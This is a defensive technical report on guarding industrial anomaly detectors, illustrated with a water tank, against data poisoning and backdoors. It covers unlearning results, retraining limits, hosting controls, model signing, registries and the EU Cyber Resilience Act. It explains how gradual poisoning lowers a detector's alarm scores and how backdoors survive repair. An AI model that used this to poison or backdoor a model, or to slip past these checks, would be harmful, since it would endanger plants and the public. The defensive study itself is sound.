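Restoring an older model is quick, but drift may have made it inaccurate. Retraining can produce an up-to-date model if there is enough clean data. Both require engineers to know when the data was last clean. Ordinary breaches raise a similar problem, because a backup may contain the intruder's changes. But engineers can get a fresh copy of the PLC's software from its manufacturer, while no one can replace past data such as last March's water levels.

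Removing only the records investigators have identified as false may not be enough. In experiments reported in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, an attacker manipulated 1% of the training data, and retraining after removing 80% of the manipulated records did not eliminate the harm. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) found that retraining undid only 40.68% of the poisoning when defenders had identified just part of it, because the model learned the trigger again from the remaining records.

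A plant would therefore do better to discard the whole suspect period than to remove individual readings. This loses some good data, but most plants record far more readings than a small detector needs. The loss matters more if the period includes the only recorded summer or a rare operating mode.

### Whether machine unlearning removes poisoning

Machine unlearning means adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain records. It could avoid the need for retraining, but the evidence on its use against poisoning is mostly discouraging. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2025) concludes that these methods are not yet "ready for prime time" and offer limited benefit over retraining. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", notes that the methods often failed in Pawelczyk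 and colleagues' tests even though all the records to be forgotten were poisoned.

How well a model can be repaired depends partly on the type of poisoning. *MUBox* (2025) tested repair methods on image classifiers whose owners already knew which records were poisoned. Several methods repaired the effects of flipped labels but left backdoors working. One of them preserved the model's accuracy, but the backdoor trigger still succeeded 35% of the time. Existing methods also deteriorate rapidly when defenders have found less than 80% of the bad records, according to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026).

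Some results are much better. A method called selective synaptic dampening, which *Corrective Machine Unlearning* also tested, removed one type of backdoor when defenders had identified only 10% of the manipulated records. Schoepf and Foster report that it healed 83.41% of the poison in their tests, compared with 93.72% for their own method. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) nearly eliminated backdoors without any of the original training data, using only a small set of samples with the same kind of corruption.

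These successes suggest that unlearning can work on a backdoor once defenders have good examples of it. Such examples are hard to get at the tank, where the false readings may look like normal operation. Unlearning also matters less there, because engineers can easily retrain a small detector. It would be more useful for a large purchased model whose training data the plant has never had, but the plant would still have to test whether the backdoor was gone.

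### Records to keep before an incident

Most of these repairs depend on records that a plant cannot create afterwards.

| Record | Use after an incident |
|---|---|
| Original readings, with the device and time | Retraining on data from any chosen period |
| The exact data, labels and preparation code for each model | Finding which models learned from false records |
| Every installed model, with its alarm threshold and hash | Dating the poisoning and restoring an earlier version |
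| Logins, data exports and changes to stored records | Linking false records to an account |
| Calibration records and hand measurements of the level | Showing when the sensor was last correct |
| A trusted test recording, kept offline | Checking the repaired detector |

NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend a registry of model versions that staff have verified, tested and approved. *Development-time threats*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, also recommends recording who had access to each dataset and model, to help with analysis after an incident. It suggests monitoring for suspicious changes to data, such as those made outside office hours. This may expose an intruder in the historian, but checking the timing of changes would not reveal false sensor readings, which arrive at the same times as true ones.

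Accounts that can retrain models should not be able to overwrite the original readings or delete old versions. Otherwise, one stolen password could let an intruder poison the detector and destroy what is needed to repair it.

The plant also has to keep these records for longer than an attack might last. A backup system that keeps 90 days of data would contain no clean readings after a 39-week attack. Storage space is seldom a good reason to delete the records sooner, because a plant the size of SWaT, with 51 signals recorded every second at eight bytes each, produces only about 13 gigabytes a year before compression.

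## Controls on where industrial models are trained and run

A plant can rely on its records to repair a poisoned model only if an attacker cannot rewrite them, and the model needs similar protection. Hosting controls govern where the plant trains and runs the model and who can access it.

### Three arrangements for the tank's detector

A waterworks can train and run its detector on its own computers. It can also send readings to a vendor's cloud, where the vendor trains the detector, and then run the detector on site. Or the vendor can both train and run the detector in the cloud, in which case the plant sends live readings and receives alarms.

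| | Trained and run on site | Trained in the vendor's cloud, run on site | Trained and run in the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the training data | Anyone who controls the sensor or PLC, historian administrators, engineers who prepare the data | The same people, plus the vendor's staff and anyone who breaks into its cloud | The same people as when only training is in the cloud |
| Who can replace the model | The plant's engineers and server administrators | The plant's administrators, and the vendor through its updates | The vendor, perhaps without the plant noticing |
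| What happens when the connection fails | The detector works and can still retrain | The detector works but slowly becomes outdated | The plant receives no alarms from the detector |
| Attacks that remain | False sensor readings, dishonest staff, intrusion into the plant's servers | All of these, plus a poisoned or backdoored update from the vendor | False sensor readings, dishonest staff, intrusion at the vendor, a deliberately cut connection |

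False sensor readings are possible wherever the computers are, because the sensor stays on the tank. Cloud hosting gives an attacker another place to steal the past readings and detector parameters that help in planning a poisoning attack.

The US Department of Energy's voluntary guidance on cloud services for OT, published on 1 December 2026, distinguishes two kinds of cloud hosting. Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026), a consultant's commentary on the guidance, explains that an operator can rent servers and run its own software on them, or buy a finished service from a vendor, which may in turn rent servers from another company. A plant that rents servers can still decide when its detector retrains, but one that buys a finished service may lose that control and may not know which companies can access its data.

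If the detector runs in the cloud, an attacker could cut the plant's internet link just before sending a false low reading for the tank level. The PLC would keep controlling the valve, but no detector would be checking the readings. The plant therefore needs a local alarm that sounds when the cloud service stops responding, and someone should then check the tank in person.

A short delay matters much less. At the inflow used in the earlier example, the level rises by 20 millimetres a minute, so it rises about 3 millimetres further if an alarm arrives ten seconds late. But a controller that issues a command every 0.05 seconds would miss 200 commands in that time, so it has to run on site.

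### Network zones under IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is an international series of standards for securing industrial control systems. Under these standards, operators divide a system into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and allow traffic between zones only through controlled connections called conduits. Operators base the zones on an assessment of what an attack on each part of the system could do, and give each zone a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against accidental or casual misuse, and level 4 protects against skilled attackers with extensive resources.

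A plant could divide the equipment around the tank like this:

| Zone | Contents | Permitted connections |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Level sensor, flow meter, PLC, valve, pump | Sends readings to the supervision zone and accepts commands only from its engineering workstation |
| Supervision | Operators' screens, engineering workstation, historian, running detector | Sends copies of records to the training zone and accepts only approved models from it |
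| Training | Copied records, training software, new models | Has no connection to the PLC and cannot write to the historian |
| Office | Email and business software | Receives reports and has no direct connection to the PLC or historian |

With these zones, a malicious email attachment on an office computer gives an intruder no direct route to the PLC. The separate training zone helps because engineers download outside software and public models there. Hostile code in one of those downloads can corrupt new models but cannot reprogram the PLC.

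Zones control which devices can exchange messages but don't check whether the messages are true, so a falsified level reading can travel from the sensor to the PLC over a permitted connection. The attacker in the simulated SWaT attacks never entered the protected network, so even perfectly maintained zones would not have stopped the attacks. Isolation is also rarely complete, because people still have to bring in software and data. Stuxnet spread partly on USB drives and reached computers that had no internet connection.

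### Accounts, protected copies and logs

Under the principle of least privilege, each person and program gets only the access that its task requires. The tank's detector therefore needs at least three separate accounts. The training account can read approved records and save a new model in a holding area. The operating account can read live readings and load approved models. Only the approval account can move a model from the holding area to the running system. None of these accounts can edit the historian.

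An intruder who steals the training account can produce a poisoned model but cannot install it. One who steals the operating account might silence current alarms but could not change the records used to train later detectors. Separating the accounts achieves little if one engineer holds all three on the same laptop, and a small plant may have only one engineer who can do the work.

A write-protected copy of the historian guards against edits to old records. Each night, software adds the day's readings to storage that allows additions but no changes or deletions. If an intruder later rewrites a month of tank levels, comparing the two versions reveals the change. The comparison would not reveal an edit made before the readings were copied, so more frequent copies leave less time for undetected tampering.

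The NSA and its partners recommend this kind of append-only record, with cryptographic signatures, so that nobody can alter data undetected. They also advise storing each permanent change to a data item as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. Their advice applies to systems both on site and in the cloud.

Audit logs record who logged in, exported data, started retraining or installed a model. They should go to a separate computer, because an intruder with administrator rights on the detector's server could otherwise erase them. CISA and its partners add that the AI system should appear in logs under its own identity, distinct from those of people and other machines. Investigators can then tell whether an engineer or the model changed a setting.

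### Checks before a retrained detector goes live

These conventional controls restrict who may change the detector, but they don't show whether an authorised retraining has taught it something false. A plant that retrains its detector therefore needs further checks.

The plant can quarantine new readings for, say, 30 days before the training software uses them. If technicians find a faulty sensor or security staff discover an intrusion during that time, the plant can exclude readings from the affected period. The delay only helps if someone checks the readings. A monthly measurement by hand would be a weak check, because an attacker who falsifies one filling cycle a week can report the true level the rest of the time.

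A float switch can cover the whole period by logging each time the water reaches it. In the earlier example, the attacker's first false readings were 0.19 below the detector's prediction, or 57 millimetres if the normal range is 300 millimetres wide. A difference that large should stand out in the log. Quarantine keeps the detector at least 30 days behind the plant, so drift may cause more false alarms.

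NSA and its partners advise that "suspicious data should not be stored". This is sensible for a dataset from outside, but deleting a plant's own suspicious readings would destroy evidence of an attack. Those readings belong in a separate archive that the training software cannot read.

**Human approval.** NSA and its partners call for verification and validation each time new data enters a model. For the tank model, an engineer who did not prepare the data could check which dates it covers, which readings the software excluded, and whether anything in the plant has changed, such as a new pump. A good F1 score alone is not enough for approval.

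A plant with 20 detectors that each retrain weekly would have to make 1,040 approval decisions a year. At half an hour each, these would take 520 hours, or roughly a third of a full-time job. Monthly retraining would cut this to 120 hours and give an attacker fewer chances to alter a detector's behavior, but it suits only a plant that changes slowly.

**Parallel running.** For a trial period, the old and new detectors receive the same live readings. Engineers need to compare their predictions as well as their alarms. In the tank example, one round of poisoning moved the predicted level by 0.095. The attacker's false reading has an error of 0.19 under the old detector and 0.095 under the new one. Neither error is large enough to raise an alarm, so comparing only alarms would show no difference.

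The trial also limits the attacker. The next false level would be 0.19 below the new detector's prediction but 0.285 below the old detector's, so the old detector would raise an alarm. Once the plant retires the old detector, the attacker can continue. A real attack may not happen while both detectors are running, so engineers should also play recorded attacks through both during the trial.

**Limits on each retraining.** A plant can also restrict how far retraining moves the alarm boundary. Let *a*₁, …, *a*ₘ be a trusted set of recorded or simulated attacks, and *g*(*a*ⱼ, *w*) the alarm score that a detector with parameters *w* gives to attack *j*. The plant accepts a new detector only if

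maxⱼ [*g*(*a*ⱼ, *w*ₒₗ𝒹) − *g*(*a*ⱼ, *w*ₙₑ𝓌)] ≤ *δ*

so that no attack's score falls by more than *δ* in one retraining. A similar limit, Δ, applies to the total fall since engineers last verified a detector thoroughly.

Suppose the false level that hides the overflow scores 0.31 and the alarm threshold is 0.2. Without a limit, the attacker needed two rounds of retraining. If *δ* is 0.02, the attacker needs six, because the score is still 0.21 after five. If Δ is 0.06, the score cannot fall below 0.25, so the alarm still sounds.

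Genuine drift can also use up the 0.06. Engineers then have to find out what changed, for example by recalibrating the sensor, before they accept the current detector as the new reference. If they accept it only because the change was gradual, the attacker can lower the score by another 0.06, to 0.19, and the alarm will fail. The limits also cover only attacks that resemble those in the trusted set. These figures are illustrative, and a plant would have to base its own on how much ordinary retraining changes the scores.

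### The December 2025 guidance on hosting

In their guidance on AI in OT, CISA and its partners focus on preventing the AI system from becoming a route into the plant. They prefer that the OT network push data out and that the AI system have no persistent access to that network. For data sent to business networks, they recommend one-way transfer and audited staging buffers, intermediate stores where the plant can check what leaves. One-way transfer can be enforced with a data diode, a device that physically passes data in only one direction.

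One-way transfer suits a maintenance forecast, which an engineer can read in the office. It is harder to apply to the tank's detector, because either alarms or a trained model must come back to the plant. If the vendor runs the detector, the plant can show its alarms on a separate screen with no connection to the PLC. If the vendor only trains it, the plant needs a controlled way to bring in each new model. One-way transfer also does not filter out false level readings before they leave the plant.

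The agencies note that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. They advise operators to ask vendors whether the devices can work on site, or at least without continuous access to the internet or the vendor's cloud. Contracts should specify where the data is stored and when operators can disable AI features, and leave control with the operator. The agencies also warn that a foreign vendor may have to obey its own government's orders, even when those orders go against the operator's interests.

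Operators should ask vendors for a control that stops retraining separately from other AI features. A plant that discovers false readings may want to stop retraining at once but keep an earlier version of its detector running. If the only control turns off every AI feature, the plant has to choose between further poisoning and having no detector.

CISA and its partners want operators to test AI systems away from production equipment first. They do not set a limit on how far an update may change a model, so operators have to set their own.

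### Operating without the model

The same agencies recommend failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. They also recommend thresholds for switching, such as a fall in the model's performance. For the tank's detector, the fallback is fixed limits in the PLC and regular inspections. A plant that loses its maintenance forecast can service pumps at set intervals, and one that loses a learned controller can restore the previous settings or have someone operate the valve by hand.

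The PLC's fixed limits rely on the same level sensor as the detector, so a fallback needs measurements that the attacker does not control, such as those from a separate float switch.

Manual operation is difficult to sustain. In *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (November 2026), the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, argues that the ability to keep operating during an attack should be central to US policy on AI security. The report cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). These are self-assessments, and some of the other 85% could presumably keep part of the plant running.

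The 48-hour figure matters less for a detector, because the PLC can control the tank without it. It matters a great deal if the model controls equipment, since tracing false records through months of data could easily take longer. Ordinary automation is then the more realistic fallback, so a plant that installs a learned controller should keep the old control program working. CISA and its partners also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose manual skills, and suggest training people to check its output with separate instruments or their own senses.

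### What NIST has added

NIST has been revising its guidance, but operators still have no final NIST document devoted to AI in OT. In January 2026, NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed new or expanded material on AI, machine learning, cloud services and edge computing, which means processing data close to the equipment. NIST released the resulting draft, the fourth revision of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), in September. The announcement lists additions on water systems, cloud convergence, network monitoring and zero trust, an approach that checks each request for access instead of trusting anything already inside the network, but it does not list AI. NIST accepted comments until 30 November, so the 2023 edition remains the latest final version.

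*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a NIST profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure that would include OT. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile*, a preliminary draft open for comment until January 2026, covers the security of AI systems in organisations generally. For now, a plant has to combine general OT security guidance with general AI guidance. CISA and its partners describe the same gap in international standards, which mostly address AI in office and business computing.

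### On site or in the cloud

A plant with capable security staff is usually better off running the detector on site. The alarms then do not depend on an internet link, fewer outsiders can reach the plant's data, and the plant's own engineers decide when to retrain the model and can keep every old version. An intruder who breaks into a cloud vendor might be able to corrupt the detectors of all its customers at once.

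A small waterworks may be unable to use these advantages. If it has one part-time technician, it might go months without anyone reading the logs or updating the detector's server. A large cloud provider can have security staff on duty at all hours and keep copies of the records that an intruder at the plant cannot erase. A vendor that serves a hundred similar plants might also notice that one tank's detector is changing differently from the others.

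*Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that many of the devices affected in the 2026 attacks on hundreds of US water systems should not have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with other systems. This is good evidence that many utilities struggle to protect their own equipment, but it does not show that moving a detector to the cloud would help. The exposed PLC would still be at the plant, and an intruder who controlled it could send false level readings to the cloud.

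Small plants also have less free help than before. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* that CISA ended six free security assessments for infrastructure operators in September 2026. The head of the OT Cyber Coalition blamed severe budget cuts. The Department of Energy offers free support with its cloud guidance, but only to electricity, oil and natural gas organisations, so a waterworks would not qualify.

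The department's guidance does not assume that the cloud suits every use, and its first stage ends in a formal decision on whether to go ahead. Ampyx Cyber notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took part in the working group alongside utilities. The guidance's caution is more persuasive because cloud companies stand to gain from wider use of their services.

A small plant can also run the detector on site, send one-way copies of its records to cloud storage that its own accounts cannot overwrite, and pay a specialist to review the logs. This gives the plant outside monitoring and safe backups without making its alarms depend on the internet.

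Someone at the plant still has to approve each retraining. If nobody can, the plant should update the detector only occasionally, under supervision, or not use a detector at all. CISA and its partners advise operators to consider whether established technology would meet their needs before choosing AI. At the tank, an independent float switch that closes the inlet valve may prevent more floods than an unsupervised detector.

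## Controls on how models are distributed and installed

Distribution controls cover how a developer publishes a model, how the model reaches the plant, and what engineers check before they install it. They matter because hosting controls do little for a plant whose model was corrupted before it arrived.

Suppose a vendor trains the tank's detector in its own cloud. The vendor packages the parameters, settings and loading code and puts them on a download server. An engineer at the waterworks downloads the package to an office computer, takes it to the training zone for testing and then copies it to the server that runs the detector. Encryption protects the package while it crosses the internet, but Sharif points out in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, that this protection ends once the download has arrived. Someone could then alter the package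 on the office computer or on the USB drive used to transfer it.

### How model signing works

Model signing lets the plant detect such changes. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, formalised a common signing format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe the format in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

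The vendor's software calculates a hash of every file in the package. It then writes a list, called a manifest, of each file's location and hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the vendor should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with that private key.

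Let *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ be the vendor's files, *H* the hash function and *M* the list of names and hashes *H*(*f*ᵢ). The signature is

*s* = Sign(private key, *M*)

The plant receives files *g*₁, …, *g*ₙ, which should be the same. It accepts them only if

Verify(public key, *M*, *s*) succeeds, and *H*(*g*ᵢ) = *H*(*f*ᵢ) for every *i*

In the following example, someone raised the detector's alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.9 after the vendor signed the package. The hashes are invented and shortened.

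| File | Hash in the signed list | Hash calculated at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
| Settings, including the threshold | a94b… | 02d7… |
| Loading code | e350… | e350… |

The second row does not match, so the plant rejects the package. If the attacker wrote the new hash into the list, the list would no longer match its signature. The plant's software also has to reject any file not on the list, or an attacker could add a malicious script.

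Signing the whole list is safer than signing each file separately, because an attacker could combine separately signed parameters from one genuine version with settings from another, and every file would pass the signature check.

### Who signs models, and how to check them offline

The clearest public examples of adoption are two model hubs. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has used OMS since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF also names Google's Kaggle, but describes only a prototype, which signs models automatically as their authors upload them. This is convenient, but a model that an intruder altered on the author's computer before the upload would still get a valid signature.

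Maruseac and colleagues thank Google, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft, among other companies, for their contributions, but no major maker of industrial controllers. Sigstore's signing software, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), is labelled "alpha", which usually means an early version that may still change. A waterworks that wants signed models will probably have to ask for them in its contract.

A plant without internet access can still check a signature. OMS supports ordinary certificates, which are files that tie a public key to its owner. With a certificate, the check needs only the model, the signature file, the vendor's root certificate and the checking software, all of which an engineer can bring in on a USB drive.

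The certificate should arrive by a different route from the model. NVIDIA instructs users to download the model, its signature and the certificate from the company's own service, so an attacker who controlled that service could replace all three with a matching set. The waterworks could instead get the certificate from the vendor's engineer at installation and use the same copy for every later update. NVIDIA also advises users to check the hash of the checking software, since a fake version could approve any model.

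OMS also allows "keyless" signing, in which the vendor signs under a login identity, such as an email address, and does not have to guard a long-lived key. However, a certificate is simpler for most plants, because the software that checks keyless signatures normally gets its list of trusted authorities from the internet, and an offline plant would have to import that list regularly.

In either case, if a thief steals the vendor's private key and the vendor cancels it, an offline plant will go on trusting the key until someone tells its staff. The vendor therefore needs a phone number or postal address for each plant, as well as a web page where it posts such notices.

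### What a valid signature does not cover

A signature shows that a package has not changed since someone with the private key signed it. The table shows how this applies to the tank's detector.

| What happened | Result of the signature check |
|---|---|
| Someone changed the parameters on the download server | Fails |
| The vendor trained the detector on false tank levels | Passes |
| An intruder changed the parameters before the vendor signed them | Passes |
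| An intruder stole the private key and signed a backdoored model | Passes |
| Someone supplied an old, genuine version with a known flaw | Passes |
| The plant retrained the detector after installing it | Fails, although nothing may be wrong |

The second row is the most important for data poisoning. Poisoned training produces an ordinary set of files, which the vendor signs in good faith, so a valid signature does not rule out poisoning. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners warn that checksums for datasets have the same limit. Google (2025), which helped develop model signing, says the guarantee it provides assumes that nobody has compromised the computers used for training.

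Signing helps protect against someone who alters a finished dataset or model, but not against a sensor that was already reporting false levels when the vendor collected the data. Red Hat therefore overstates the protection when it lists "model or dataset poisoning" among the attacks that signing helps prevent.

Vendors can make theft of a private signing key less likely by keeping it in a hardware device that signs with the key without releasing it. Sigstore's software supports such devices through the PKCS #11 standard. An intruder on the vendor's network might still get the device to sign a malicious model, but could not copy the key and use it for years.

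The last row matters for any detector that learns on site. Each retraining changes the parameters, so the vendor's signature no longer matches. After the checks on retraining, the plant has to sign the new version with its own key. Otherwise it cannot tell an approved detector from one that an intruder has substituted.

### Provenance records and bills of materials

A plant needs other documents to learn anything about what happened before signing. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion on the signing project's GitHub page, a developer with the username ralphbean distinguishes a signature, which covers integrity and authenticity, from two other documents. A provenance record describes how the model was built, and a bill of materials lists what went into it, including datasets, software and any earlier model it is based on.

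An AI bill of materials for the tank's detector might look like this.

| Entry | Example | What the plant still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Tank records from March to May, with their hash | That the sensors reported true levels |
| Excluded data | 12 April, sensor replaced | That the vendor found every bad period |
| Base model | Name, version and hash | That its developer trained it honestly |
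| Software | Each library and its version | That the list is complete |
| Tests | Recorded overflow attacks, all detected | That other attacks would also raise the alarm |

The records are most useful once someone discovers a problem. If the vendor learns in July that an intruder controlled the level sensor from 10 to 24 April, it can search its bills of materials and warn every customer whose detector was trained on those readings. Without these records, it might have to suspect every model it has sold. Google hopes to extend signing to datasets and eventually to automate much of this tracing.

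A bill of materials is only the vendor's statement. Sharif notes that CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for such lists, document a model's history without cryptographic verification. A vendor can include the list in the signed package, but a valid signature only shows that nobody has edited the list since it was signed, not that the vendor listed every dataset or described each one truthfully.

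New Zealand's NCSC and its partners suggest a stronger check, the reproducible build. The developer releases the components and instructions, and the user builds the model and compares its checksum with the published one. This is harder for a neural network than for ordinary software, because training involves random choices and different processors can round numbers differently. The vendor would have to fix the random choices and specify the equipment, which is realistic for a small autoencoder but seldom for a large language model.

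A successful rebuild shows that the parameters came from the stated data and code and were not replaced after training. The data could still be poisoned. If the March records contain false levels, the plant's rebuilt detector will learn the same false levels as the original, and the two checksums will match.

Maruseac and colleagues planned to add information on training data, model version and hardware to the OMS format. Sharif's draft, which is an individual proposal and not an adopted standard, goes further and proposes an unbroken cryptographic chain from the training data to each of a model's outputs. Even a complete chain would begin with the sensor's reading, whether or not it was accurate.

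### Rules for model hubs and internal registries

Public hubs can scan uploads for hostile code, but a plant should not rely on their scans. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners cite 2025 research in which malicious model files still reached popular platforms without being flagged. They still recommend model scanners but warn that the tools' effectiveness can be hard to verify. Scanning takes little effort, so it is worth doing both at the hub and at the plant, preferably with different software.

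An attacker can also publish a package under a name that differs from the real one by a letter, or copy a well-known project's description, as in the imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. Reused names are harder to notice. If a vendor closes its hub account and the hub lets someone else register the name, the new owner can put a hostile model at the old address. Plant software that fetches the model by name would then install the hostile one, even though the name is correct. Hubs can prevent this by permanently retiring the names of deleted accounts.

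The plant can protect itself by setting its software to accept only a model file with an approved hash. A hash identifies one exact file, whereas a label such as "latest" can refer to a different file every week, and a publisher can usually move even a numbered label to another file. The check blocks both lookalike models and replacements uploaded by a new owner of the name.

An internal registry puts these rules in one place. It is a store of approved models inside the plant's network, and the servers that run models can load from nowhere else. A new detector would enter it in this order:

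1. An engineer downloads the package to an isolated computer and checks the signature.
2. Scanners look for hostile code, and the engineer rejects formats that can run code when a weights-only file would do.
3. The engineer tests the detector on trusted recordings, including staged attacks.
4. A second person approves it, and the registry records its hash, version, bill of materials and alarm threshold.
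5. The detector's server checks the hash again immediately before loading.

The final check detects changes made to a model between approval and use. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) likewise recommend in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that users verify models when they are uploaded to a hub, when they are deployed, and when they become inputs to other models. The registry should also reject versions older than the current one unless an engineer deliberately rolls back, since an old version can have a known flaw even if its signature is valid.

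The list of approved files has to include software libraries, because a compromised library can do harm even when the detector itself is sound. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners mention a 2024 case in which attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it also installed a cryptocurrency miner.

The same agencies suggest that users alter a model slightly before using it, for example by pruning it (removing some of its parameters) or training it a little further. This can disrupt malware hidden in the parameters and some kinds of poisoning, but it often makes the model perform somewhat worse. It also breaks the vendor's signature and makes the vendor's test results out of date, so the plant should check the signature first and repeat the tests afterwards. Altering a small detector whose parameters have no room for a hidden program is probably not worth the trouble.

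### One model at many plants

A vendor may sell the same detector to a hundred waterworks. If someone plants a backdoor in an update to the detector, every customer that installs the update receives the same backdoor and trigger. CISA and its partners list "cascading compromise" among the possible effects of cybersecurity risks in industrial AI.

Sharing a detector can make it more likely that many plants are affected at once, even if the average number affected stays the same. Suppose that each of 100 plants trains its own detector and that each detector independently has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. On average, one plant a year is affected. The chance that at least one is affected is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, but the chance that ten or more are affected in the same year is less than one in ten million. If all 100 plants share one detector with the same 1% risk, the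 average is still one plant a year, but there is a 1% chance that all of them are affected together.

For a country's water supply, the second situation is much worse. When one waterworks floods, its neighbours can lend pumps and staff, but not if they have all flooded too. A shared model is also a more attractive target, because one successful attack reaches a hundred plants. However, a specialist vendor may protect and test its model far better than a small waterworks could, so its risk may be well below 1%. A customer that finds a backdoor can also warn the other 99.

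Staged installation limits the damage from a faulty update while keeping some of the benefits of sharing. The vendor might send an update to three plants in the first week, 20 in the third and the rest in the fifth. If the update causes a burst of false alarms at the first three plants, only they have to restore the old version. Those three should differ in size and water source, or the trial may miss faults that appear only in other conditions.

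A dormant backdoor would probably pass this trial, so staging works best against crude poisoning and honest mistakes. Using different models helps more against a backdoor. The most important plants could, for example, run a second detector from another supplier. The two detectors should not be built on the same public model, which is one reason to read the suppliers' bills of materials.

Staging also delays urgent repairs. A plant cannot wait five weeks to fix a flaw in the loading code that attackers are already exploiting. Vendors can avoid this delay by shipping security fixes for the software separately from new model parameters, so that a plant can install the fix at once while the new model goes through its trial.

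### Whether to restrict who can download a model

Keeping the model from attackers is one way to hinder them. The best argument for this is that, in the live-retraining experiments, poison prepared for one type of network failed against another. A vendor that publishes its detector gives every attacker a copy to practise on. Keeping plant data secret helps for a similar reason. CISA and its partners warn that attackers can use a central collection of operating data to plan more precisely targeted physical damage.

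Keeping the model secret helps much less against simple contamination. Someone who can edit the historian can copy recorded attacks into the training set without seeing the model, and the benchmark of eleven detectors showed how much damage this can do. A supplier that sends doctored pictures does not need the model's parameters either.

A model sold to customers is also hard to keep secret. An attacker can buy a controller with an embedded detector and try to extract its parameters, or steal the file from a plant with weak security. Secrecy is more practical for a detector that each plant retrains on its own data, because its parameters are unique to the plant and a stolen copy gradually becomes outdated.

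Restricting access to a model also makes it harder for defenders to check. Outside researchers cannot search a closed model's parameters for backdoors, and they can test its behaviour only to the extent the vendor allows. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners advise organisations to look for models with good transparency about training data and testing, and say that understanding how a model works makes poisoning easier to identify. Public models can be inspected, but thousands of people may download one without any of them looking for a backdoor, and anyone can upload an altered copy.

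For industrial detectors, the better compromise is probably to share the parameters with customers and independent testers under contract, but not with the public. The agencies mention that contracts can include audit rights. General-purpose models that many companies adapt are different because wide inspection is more valuable and the parameters are unlikely to stay secret. In either case, controls on who can publish or replace a model matter more than controls on who can download it, because an attacker with permission to replace the parameters can complete the attack, while reading them only helps the attacker prepare.

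### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law, will require manufacturers to adopt some of these controls. It covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, so it would normally apply to a PLC with an embedded model or a detector that a vendor sells as software. A waterworks that trains a detector for its own use is not putting a product on the market, so it has no manufacturer's duties. Software that customers only access remotely is also not a covered product in itself, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

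The duties start at different times. The table summarises the Act's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and applies it to a vendor that sells the tank's detector.

| Duty | Applies from | For the detector's vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 | Report an intruder who put hostile code into its updates |
| Assess risks and take care with outside components | 11 December 2027 | Examine any pre-trained model it builds in |
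| Protect data, programs and settings from unauthorised changes | 11 December 2027 | Signature checks would be one way to do this |
| Draw up a software bill of materials | 11 December 2027 | List at least the main software components |
| Distribute updates securely and deal with vulnerabilities | 11 December 2027 | Continue for at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter |

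In December 2026, manufacturers have to report but do not yet have to meet the security requirements. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, they must give an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident. The duty falls on manufacturers, so a waterworks that only uses the detector does not have to report under this Act. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page is therefore too broad in saying that "all entities" must now report.

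Reporting also covers products already in use, including ones the manufacturer no longer supports, as Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains. Manufacturers do not have to search old products for problems, but they must report any they learn about.

Whether a vendor must report a poisoned model depends on how it was poisoned. The Act counts an incident as severe if it can harm a product's ability to protect the integrity of important data or functions, or if it can lead to malicious code. A backdoor in the parameters is not code in the usual sense, but a break-in that planted one in the vendor's training system would probably meet the first condition. The duty to report is much less clear if someone at a single plant poisons the detector through its own level sensor, because the vendor's systems are untouched. The vendor would have to decide whether a detector that can be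 retrained this way has a flaw that the attacker exploited.

The Act mentions data poisoning directly in one place, Recital 51 of its explanatory introduction, which says that the risk assessment for a product that is also a high-risk AI system should consider it. If such a product meets the Act's security requirements and its official declaration shows the required level of protection, it also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Commission may issue further guidance on how the two laws fit together in practice. The Commission's final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, published on 27 July 2026, is not binding.

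The rules on updates suit industrial plants fairly well. Manufacturers should normally provide automatic security updates, but recital 56 exempts products for industrial settings where an automatic update could interfere with operations, so plants can install updates in stages. Where technically feasible, manufacturers must also provide security updates separately from new functions, so a customer does not have to accept a retrained model to get an urgent fix.

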